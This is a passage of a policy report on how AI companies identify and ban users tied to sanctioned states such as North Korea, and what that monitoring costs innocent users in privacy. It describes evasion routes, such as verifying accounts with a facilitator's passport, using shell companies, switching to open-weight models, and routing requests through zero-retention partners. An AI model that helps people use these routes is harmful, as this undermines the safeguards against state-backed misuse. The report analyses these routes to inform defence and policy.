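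Ten attempts are too few to measure Kimi K3's success rate precisely. If the true rate is 10 percent, a hacker who can retry freely would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts. Retrying uses computing time and would give a real company's defenders more chances to notice. The NCSC says that current frameworks are noisy and fairly easy to detect.

Hardware is another limit, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* notes. The strongest open-weight models need expensive machines, although North Koreans in China could probably rent them. A worker who only needs help with web pages could use a much smaller model.

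### Identity checks

Identity checks could make replacement accounts harder to get. In 2025, OpenAI announced one for organisations that wanted its most advanced models, to reduce unsafe use (Singh, 2025, *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*). OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now says that the company may require an identity check, a business check or both for certain products and models, but doesn't list them. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. Those who fail keep the access they already had.

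Anthropic also verifies the identity of only some users. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says the company may ask for a physical identity document and a live selfie when someone wants to use certain capabilities, or as part of its routine and safety checks. In June 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson said new wording in the company's privacy policy applied to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). The check gives these users a way to appeal.

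These checks should stop some people with false identities. The face-swapped identity documents that Microsoft found are much less useful if the company requires the physical document and compares it with a live face.

Identity checks would work less well against someone who has a willing helper. One of North Korea's facilitators could verify an AI account with their own passport and face, then let a worker use it. Business checks have a similar weakness, because a shell company can have genuine registration papers, and the Wang network had shell companies.

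Criminals have beaten identity checks in other industries. Anthropic reports that GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking extortion group, stockpiled verified accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges and online marketplaces. Those businesses have a strong financial interest in knowing their customers, so AI companies may not do better at verifying theirs.

OpenAI's limit of one account per person may be the most useful part of its system, because a worker who loses a verified account has to find another person, not just another email address. But workers may easily be able to afford this. If a helper charged $500 for each account, that would be 5 percent of the $10,000 an average IT worker earns a month. The cost would become a serious problem only if OpenAI kept finding the accounts quickly.

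Most IT workers may not need to pass OpenAI's check, because failing it doesn't remove access to its ordinary models, which are good enough for web development. Requiring a check from every user would close that gap, but OpenAI would have to collect documents from a very large number of innocent people to catch at most a few thousand IT workers.

### Sharing between companies

If OpenAI bans a North Korean worker who then moves to Claude, Anthropic starts with no record of what the worker did on ChatGPT. Companies can reduce this problem by telling each other what they have found.

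AI companies already tell each other about some of the misuse they find. When Anthropic investigated the Chinese studio behind the fake dating profiles, it found the studio using several companies' models for different jobs, and it gave those companies the relevant details. It also shared findings about weapons developers who worked on more than one AI company's platform. OpenAI told other companies about the false job applicants it found in 2025. In each case, the company passed on what it had learned from a particular investigation. The companies don't report how many further bans resulted.

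The information also goes out of date quickly, because an email address is no longer useful once the user replaces it. A network address may belong to a service that thousands of other people use, so banning everyone who matches a shared list would exclude some innocent customers. Waiting for more evidence would let the worker keep using the model. When keys are stolen, the account details identify the victim. A description of how a group behaves should stay useful longer than a list of addresses, but it takes more work to apply. Companies also have to consider users' privacy before sharing personal data.

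Banned users have the most reason to switch to the AI companies that are least likely to cooperate on enforcement. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and several other Chinese AI companies of using fraudulent accounts themselves, so it's hard to imagine them helping Anthropic enforce its bans. Even a cooperative developer of open-weight models can't take back a model once somebody has downloaded it.

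### What sanctions law requires

A 2016 executive order bars American companies from exporting services or technology to North Korea, directly or indirectly, and freezes the property of the country's government and ruling party. American companies therefore probably can't serve a North Korean IT worker in China either, because the worker earns money for the state.

A company can owe a civil penalty even if it didn't know whom it was serving. In March 2026, the brokerage firm TradeStation agreed to pay $1,110,661 after failures in its controls let people in Iran, Syria and Crimea trade securities, according to the law firm Lewis Brisbois. KPMG's *U.S. OFAC announces $1.1 million settlement with online brokerage firm* (2026) notes that the company reported the 481 apparent violations itself and that the Treasury didn't consider them egregious. The settlement averaged about $2,300 per apparent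 violation.

Penalties are much larger when a company knows about its violations. Exodus, which makes software for storing cryptocurrency, banned use of its product in embargoed countries, but its staff helped some customers in Iran get round a partner exchange's controls. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the Treasury calculated a base penalty of $4,774,400 for 12 egregious violations and 242 others, and settled for about $3.1 million.

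For small transactions, the legal maximum was $377,700 per violation in 2025. Twelve violations at that rate come to $4,532,400, which leaves exactly $1,000 for each of the other 242. If the Treasury treated an AI company the same way, 100 North Korean accounts that the company hadn't noticed might cost it only $100,000. The total could be far higher if the Treasury counted every payment or session as a separate violation.

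This gives an AI company a strong reason to ban a North Korean user once it knows who the user is, but a weaker reason to look for such users. The Treasury partly makes up for this by reducing penalties for companies that cooperate or report their own violations. The Exodus case suggests that a list of supported countries isn't much protection if employees ignore it.

Much larger penalties are possible. In 2023, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance agreed to a civil penalty of $3.4 billion, the largest in the Treasury's history. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, Binance's violations included matching trades between Americans and users in places such as North Korea and Iran. But the penalty was mainly for failing to prevent and report money laundering, so it is a poor guide to the penalty for serving North Korean customers alone.

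No AI company is publicly known to have paid a penalty for letting North Koreans use its models, although Anthropic and Google have published accounts of such use. The companies may have reported these cases privately, or the Treasury may prefer to get their help rather than penalize them. A large penalty may also be hard to justify over a free account or a cheap subscription.

The US government has also tried to use export law to control who can access a model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling access to both models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic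 “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the order raised questions about whether export law covers merely using a model. The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). The legal question matters little for North Korea, because sanctions already forbid the service. A rule based on nationality also has the same weakness as a ban, because a North Korean IT worker using a stolen American identity would appear to be American.

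### Do bans do more than move the activity?

Bans probably haven't stopped North Korea's IT workers, as a group, from using AI. Anthropic announced its bans in August 2025, but in October 2026 Microsoft still put Jasper Sleet, its name for these workers, at the highest stage of AI adoption. Microsoft doesn't say whether they had returned to Claude or switched to something else.

Their use might have grown faster without the bans, though. A banned worker loses time, may have to pay a helper, and risks buying access from a thief. Each new account also gives investigators another chance to spot a mistake. When Anthropic traced Alibaba's accounts, it found that some also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, another Chinese company.

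The argument from intelligence is more complicated, because most of the intelligence comes from watching an account before the ban, as in MuddyWater's case. By that reasoning, a company might sometimes do better to leave an account open and watch it. Sanctions law makes this risky with North Korea, because an American company that knowingly kept providing the service could face the maximum penalty. The company would also be helping the user while it watched.

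How much a ban achieves probably depends on what the user needs the model for. An IT worker who builds web pages can use several companies' models or many open-weight ones, so a ban mostly moves the work to another model. A ban matters more to a hacker who needs a model that can break into a well-defended network, because only a few commercial models are much good at this and their developers guard them more closely. The FBI attributes the thefts from Bybit in 2025 and Binance in October 2026 to TraderTraitor, which after those thefts could afford almost any reseller's price. But if the group really has only about a dozen hackers, the days they spend regaining access could set it back more than the money spent.

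## What does account monitoring cost in privacy?

An AI company has to screen every account because it doesn't know in advance which ones belong to people working for sanctioned states. Nearly everyone it screens is innocent. How much privacy these people lose depends on how often a stranger reads their conversations, how long the company keeps those conversations, and who else can see them.

### What the companies scan

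OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that analyse what ChatGPT users write and how they behave. They include classifiers, language models that reason about a conversation, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. When a system flags something, a trained reviewer looks at the exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant patterns in the user's earlier behaviour, so one flagged message can lead a stranger to read far more of what the user wrote.

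OpenAI collects much more than chats. Under its *Europe privacy policy*, updated in June 2026, it collects uploaded files, payment details, network addresses, time zones and device identifiers. It also receives information from security partners. An investigator could use these records to notice that someone who claims to live in Texas keeps Chinese working hours. The same records show roughly where and when every other customer uses ChatGPT.

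Anthropic also screens consumer chats automatically. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets detailed limits on when staff can read stored conversations, but these cover organisations that use its strongest models and previously had zero data retention, not people with ordinary Claude accounts. By default, nobody at the company can read these organisations' conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can get access in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

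Google uses human reviewers for Gemini too, including some from outside service providers. They also read conversations that aren't suspected of misuse. In March 2025, Google told users to turn off the Gemini Apps Activity setting if they didn't want reviewers to read their future conversations. But with the setting off, a conversation disappears unless the user returns to it within 72 hours, according to TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats*.

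Investigations can also expose the data of people who never signed up with the company investigating. When Anthropic studied the requests that Chinese AI companies had secretly forwarded to Claude, it found names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of those companies' users. These users had no reason to think that anyone at Anthropic would see their conversations.

### How long they keep it

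The companies treat ordinary chats similarly. Anthropic removes deleted Claude chats from its systems within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives the same period for deleted chats and says OpenAI may keep temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety purposes. When people turn off their history, Google saves their new chats for up to 72 hours, at least in the version of Gemini it provides to organisations. In that version, the organisation's administrators can also keep employees' saved conversations indefinitely.

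Retention rules differ more for chats that are flagged or reviewed. Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and the scores from its classifiers for up to seven. OpenAI gives no fixed period for content or accounts it has banned, and says only that it may keep the data to protect its services from fraud and abuse. In its 2025 notice, Google said it kept conversations that human reviewers had seen for up to three years, separately from the user's account, so deleting a chat from the account didn't delete the reviewed copy.

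Anthropic's two-year retention period can begin with an automated flag, before anyone has confirmed that the user did something wrong. Its page lists no shorter period for flags that a reviewer later dismisses. So if a classifier flags an innocent person's chat, that person may lose control of the chat for two years and never hear about the flag.

Companies may also have to keep data longer than they want to. In 2025, the court in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that users had deleted. OpenAI had told users it would delete such chats within 30 days unless the law required it to keep them. Logs kept for account monitoring can therefore become evidence in unrelated lawsuits.

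### When the police or other companies find out

OpenAI's published test for notifying the police is about violence, and is met when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI loosened this test after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. An automated system and then a human reviewer had examined the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June. OpenAI banned the account but told the Canadian government that it had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" it then required for a referral.

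OpenAI discovered the attacker's second account only after the shooting, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*. OpenAI no longer requires a user to reveal the target, method and timing of an attack before it notifies authorities. It said it would have reported the first account under the new rules.

*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, argues that the law should require companies to report clear threats, and that independent experts should decide difficult cases. This would take some of the most serious decisions away from the companies, but more people would read private conversations, including those of users who turn out to be harmless.

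None of this fits a North Korean IT worker who may have only repaired web pages and threatened nobody. Companies can report such people under much broader terms. OpenAI may share personal data with governments and "industry peers" if it decides, "in our sole discretion", that someone has broken its terms. Google's general privacy policy lets the company share data when it believes in good faith that disclosure is reasonably necessary to enforce its terms or prevent fraud.

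When a government requests user data, Anthropic says it provides the data only in response to valid legal process, such as a warrant, or in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety. It also promises to tell users about such requests, with some exceptions. Tech Jack Solutions, citing several reviews of the privacy policy that took effect in July 2026, reports that Anthropic can also share conversations with law enforcement on its own initiative, even without a request, based on a "good faith" belief. Privacy advocates objected that this sharing did not have to meet a formal legal threshold.

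The biology cases in Anthropic's September report show how this sharing can affect people who may have done nothing harmful. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names from the public because identifying them could put them at risk. But in one case it gave its findings to government authorities and other AI companies, and it doesn't say whether those findings included names.

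Sharing can also spread a mistake. If OpenAI wrongly concludes that a freelancer is North Korean and passes on the account's details, the freelancer could lose access to Claude and Gemini as well. OpenAI's policy permits this sharing but contains no promise to tell the other companies if the freelancer wins an appeal.

### An invented example of false alarms

Suppose an AI company has 100 million accounts and 2,000 of them belong to operators from sanctioned states. An automated screen catches 90 percent of these operators and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. These numbers are invented, and the screen is probably better than any real one at recognising IT workers.

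The screen flags 1,800 operators and about 100,000 other people. Fewer than 2 percent of the people it flags are operators, even though it wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of innocent users, because innocent users outnumber operators by about 50,000 to one.

Now suppose the company runs a second, independent check on the people the screen flagged, such as comparing their sign-up details with known traces. This check still flags 70 percent of the operators and 1 percent of the innocent people.

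| Stage | Operators | Other people | Share who are operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 2,000 | 99,998,000 | 0.002% |
| After the first screen | 1,800 | About 100,000 | 1.8% |
| After the second check | 1,260 | About 1,000 | 56% |

The second check makes the flags far more accurate, but it also wrongly removes 540 operators from the list. Including the 200 that the first screen missed, 740 operators go undetected. If the company banned everyone still on the list, nearly half of them would be innocent.

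How much privacy users lose depends on how the second check is done. If employees do it by reading conversations, they will read those of about 79 innocent people for each operator they find. At ten minutes per account, this would take eight or nine full-time reviewers a year, which a large AI company could easily afford. If the check is automatic, employees need to read conversations only from the 2,260 accounts left after it.

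If the two checks are independent, the company could first run the check that doesn't use conversations and still get the same final list. The content screen would then examine about one million accounts instead of 100 million. In practice, most users would still have their conversations scanned, because companies also look for other dangers, such as threats of violence.

The two checks are probably less independent than assumed. If the first flags people partly because they use a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location, a second check based on network addresses will tend to flag the same people. If the second check kept 10 percent of the innocent accounts on the list, about 10,000 innocent people would remain, and only 11 percent of the flags would be correct.

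### Who gets flagged by mistake

Monitoring would wrongly flag some users more often than others. A freelancer might write several versions of a résumé, work for five clients and log in at odd hours. Someone helping a relative apply for jobs might write as that relative. In an AI company's logs, both could look like participants in the IT-worker scheme.

Like the workers Microsoft observed, people who write in a second language ask models to translate messages, correct their tone and explain what a colleague meant. A Korean developer in Canada who does this through a VPN would match several warning signs without having any connection to the North Korean government.

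VPN users share network addresses with strangers. Anthropic found two surveillance operations linked to Chinese security agencies using the same commercial VPN exit point, and it uses shared addresses like this one to map related accounts. This may help an investigator, but journalists, travellers and people who dislike tracking could be using the same address.

People from sanctioned countries have the most to lose from account monitoring. It could mistake an Iranian student in Germany for an analyst in Iran's security services, because both may write in Persian and ask about Iranian politics. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't offer their models inside Iran. If a dissident in Tehran uses Claude through a VPN, a ban is therefore correct under Anthropic's rules, even though the dissident may be hiding from the same government that the monitoring is meant to hinder.

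### Bans and appeals

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals in the same period and overturned 42,000 bans. In the second half of 2025, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans.

The share of successful appeals against Anthropic's bans rose from about 3 percent to nearly 11 percent. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake or reviewed appeals more generously. The mix of bans could also have changed, since networks that resell Claude or copy its abilities open thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic doesn't break down its bans by reason, so outsiders can't tell how many involved sanctioned states.

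The 42,000 overturned bans are less than 0.4 percent of all bans in the period, but the share of bans that were wrong may be higher because many innocent people probably never appeal, especially if they had a free account and can switch to another chatbot. Applying the 11 percent success rate of appeals to all bans would give 1.2 million wrongful bans, which is probably too high because people who know they are innocent have more reason to appeal. Some successful appeals may also have come from dishonest users with convincing stories.

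Even a fair appeals process helps few people if most don't use it. Anthropic received about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. If the 1,000 innocent people in the invented example appealed at that rate and all of them won, 35 would get their accounts back. The real number might be higher, since innocent people appeal more readily, but it would have to be many times higher for appeals to correct most of the mistaken bans.

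Users can also appeal a ban more effectively if they know what the company saw. A freelancer who learns that several résumés caused the ban can explain them. But an IT worker for a sanctioned state would learn from the same explanation to use a separate account for each name. A company could reduce this risk by giving only the general reason, such as suspected false identity, and having an employee who had no part in the ban review the evidence.

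European law has made a little information about this monitoring public. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers automated detection, reports from users and action against accounts, and the law also requires figures on complaints. But the report applies only to certain features of Claude's website and app, so it doesn't fully describe how Anthropic treats European users.

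### Summaries and technical matches

Companies can learn something about misuse without having employees read conversations. Clio, the tool that helped Anthropic's investigators find a Russian-speaking malware developer, uses a language model to summarise conversations. It then groups similar summaries and describes each group. An analyst might see that many people are asking for help with job applications without seeing anyone's words. Clio leaves out groups with too few people because describing them could identify someone.

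When it introduced Clio in December 2024, Anthropic tested whether private details survived each stage of this process and found that very few reached the final descriptions. Anthropic ran those tests itself and used its own model to help grade the results, so the model could have missed the same details when grading the summaries as when writing them.

Clio is better at showing broad patterns than at finding a few rare users. In the invented example, only one account in 50,000 belongs to an operator. Clio would group an IT worker's requests with those of the many other people building web pages, and a more unusual operator's requests might form a group too small for it to show. Clio could still help if hundreds of accounts suddenly made similar requests, such as producing résumés in bulk. But investigators would then need to identify the accounts' owners, and the summaries would no longer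 protect those users' privacy.

Matching technical traces, as Anthropic did with the Contagious Interview accounts, avoids reading conversations. Companies use a similar approach for images of child sexual abuse, comparing the fingerprints of uploaded files with those of known images. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, and 12,614 of them came from fingerprint matches.

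A match to a file's fingerprint is strong evidence because the file itself is illegal. A network address is only a clue about who is using it, and addresses get reassigned. Technical matching intrudes less than reading users' chats, but it is still surveillance of every user, because the company must collect and keep data about their connections, which can reveal where they live and travel.

### Zero data retention

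Business customers with zero data retention get much more privacy than ordinary users. Automated systems still check each interaction as it happens, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), and OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so it can review and report them. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of other API customers' use for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Ordinary ChatGPT users can't choose zero retention, even with a paid subscription.

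Banks, hospitals and law firms have good reason to want this protection because their prompts may contain other people's financial records, diagnoses or legal secrets. A company that keeps none of this data also can't lose it in a breach or hand it over to a court.

Zero data retention can also hide misuse. The platform that gave biologists in unsupported countries access to Claude sent their requests through a service with zero data retention. Anthropic says this hid the content of the requests. Its classifier could still block requests in real time, but the company couldn't review the platform's past conversations. Anthropic probably learned much of what it knows from the developers' use of other Claude accounts to build the platform. After Anthropic banned those accounts, the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention.

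No public evidence connects the platform to North Korea, but a North Korean group could hide its requests in the same way.

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring all customers of its most capable models to let it keep their data for 30 days. It argued that its systems can detect some attacks only by comparing many requests. The company expected the change to be unpopular and to hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

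OpenAI agreed that companies need to look at more than one request. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. But in August, OpenAI announced a different solution, called Private Safety Processing. The customer keeps the conversations on its own systems, or OpenAI stores them in encrypted form while the customer holds the keys. Automated software looks for patterns across the conversations and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of any problem. OpenAI can act on that information, but even then its staff can't read the conversations.

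This protects innocent customers well, but it makes mistakes harder to correct. An employee who sees only "cyberattack, high severity" can't tell a hacker from a security team testing its employer's network. OpenAI lets customers appeal by voluntarily sharing more information, so an honest customer may have to give up some of the privacy it paid for. Because customers choose what to share, a dishonest one can also submit only the conversations that look harmless.

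Anthropic moved towards a similar arrangement in September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets businesses keep the data in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic's software checks it for serious misuse and stolen credentials. The software sends warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can again use the strongest public models with zero data retention, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. For everyone else, the default is still 30 days of retention.

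Sending the warnings to the customer makes sense when the customer is the victim. If a hacker steals a bank's API key, the bank will want to know, and it can check its own staff better than Anthropic can. But when the customer is misusing the model, as with the biology platform, the warnings go to the wrong people. Anthropic says its classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to customers with temporary zero retention, and that it can withdraw the arrangement if they misuse it. It still has to choose those customers carefully, because it sees much less of their activity once it has approved them.

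OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer to investigate or prevent severe risks, and then let employees review what its classifiers flag. It must give the customer written notice in advance, which is fair to an innocent business but could let a guilty one move elsewhere before the investigation starts.

Researchers are still working on systems that would depend less on trusting the AI company. In the 2026 talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali proposes combining encryption with confidential computing, in which special hardware protects data while a program is using it. Another method, remote attestation, lets an outsider check which software is running. Users could then verify that a safety system sends out only a warning, not their conversations. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are particularly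 difficult because a company could change what the software reports after the user has checked it.

### Passports and faces

Identity checks remove some of the guesswork from monitoring, but they require documents that are much more dangerous if they leak. Since July 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed it to ask people with consumer accounts to prove their age or identity "in certain circumstances". Techzine notes that the policy doesn't define those circumstances beyond keeping the service safe and secure.

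The checks can include measurements of a person's face, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. If those measurements leak, the person can't replace them as they would a password. The Next Web also reports that a security incident involving Persona, an identity-checking company, left about 2,500 files accessible on a system authorised for US government use. It isn't clear how sensitive those files were, but the incident illustrates the risk of giving a passport to an AI company's supplier, which the user may never have heard of.

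Some American law treats facial measurements as especially sensitive. In Illinois, a company that collects them without proper consent can owe $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, and Facebook settled a case under that law for $650 million. These penalties encourage companies to ask for consent, but consent means little if a person needs the account for work and would lose it by refusing.

The number of people affected depends on when the company asks for identity documents. In the invented example, it could ask all 100 million users, the roughly 102,000 accounts flagged by the first screen, or the 2,260 left after the second. If it waited until after the second screen, only about 1,000 innocent people would have to hand over documents, but the 740 operators it had missed would never be asked. Checking everyone wouldn't catch all of them either, since some could use a facilitator's passport and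 face.

The identity check itself may frighten people from sanctioned countries. An Iranian exile who uses Claude to write about Iran's government has a strong reason not to link those conversations to a passport. If the exile refuses the check and loses the account, the loss would appear in Anthropic's figures as another ban.

### How much monitoring is justified?

Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation have long opposed scanning private messages without reason to suspect the people who wrote them. The argument is especially strong for chatbots, because people ask them about illnesses, debts and legal trouble that they may not have mentioned to anyone else. Some people won't ask a question if they think a stranger might read it. Governments could also find other uses for monitoring that companies introduced to detect spies. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5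 Change AI Security* calls safety monitoring and potential government visibility "adjacent concepts".

AI companies can say that software does nearly all the scanning and that people mainly see what it flags. That is less reassuring for the groups whose conversations it flags most often. A refugee from North Korea, for example, could reasonably feel watched even if most users never notice the monitoring. Companies can also point to limits on government access. Anthropic reports receiving between 0 and 99 US national security demands in 2024, the narrowest range it gives. But that figure predates most of the disclosures about sanctioned states, and it doesn't cover information that a company volunteers to the government.

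European data-protection law allows monitoring but requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as necessary. It also restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects. OpenAI tells European users that they can object when it processes their data on the basis of its "legitimate interests", a legal ground that can cover fraud prevention.

AI companies have a good security reason to keep some records. If a North Korean operator could have all records of a ban deleted, the company would find it harder to recognise the same person next month. The law lets a company keep using someone's data despite their objection if it has compelling reasons, but that mainly justifies keeping information about people whose misuse it has confirmed. Keeping a score for seven years because a classifier once made a mistake seems much harder to defend. A company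 could delete dismissed flags after a few weeks and lose very little, apart from some data for improving its classifiers.

The security teams' case is strongest for hacking. The Russian group that stole email from at least eight organisations used AI agents for many separate tasks, and no single request would have revealed the whole operation. Without stored conversations, Anthropic would have known much less about whom the group had targeted and what it had stolen. Storing everyone's conversations for a short time seems a reasonable loss of privacy in exchange for that information, particularly if employees can read only what the system has flagged and can't hide that they did.

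The case for scanning more conversations is weaker for North Korea's IT-worker scheme, although the companies have documented it better than any other North Korean use of AI. Most of the workers' requests look like anyone else's, so more scanning would mainly flag more innocent users. Sign-up data, payment records and network addresses probably help more in finding these workers than reading their conversations about web pages does.
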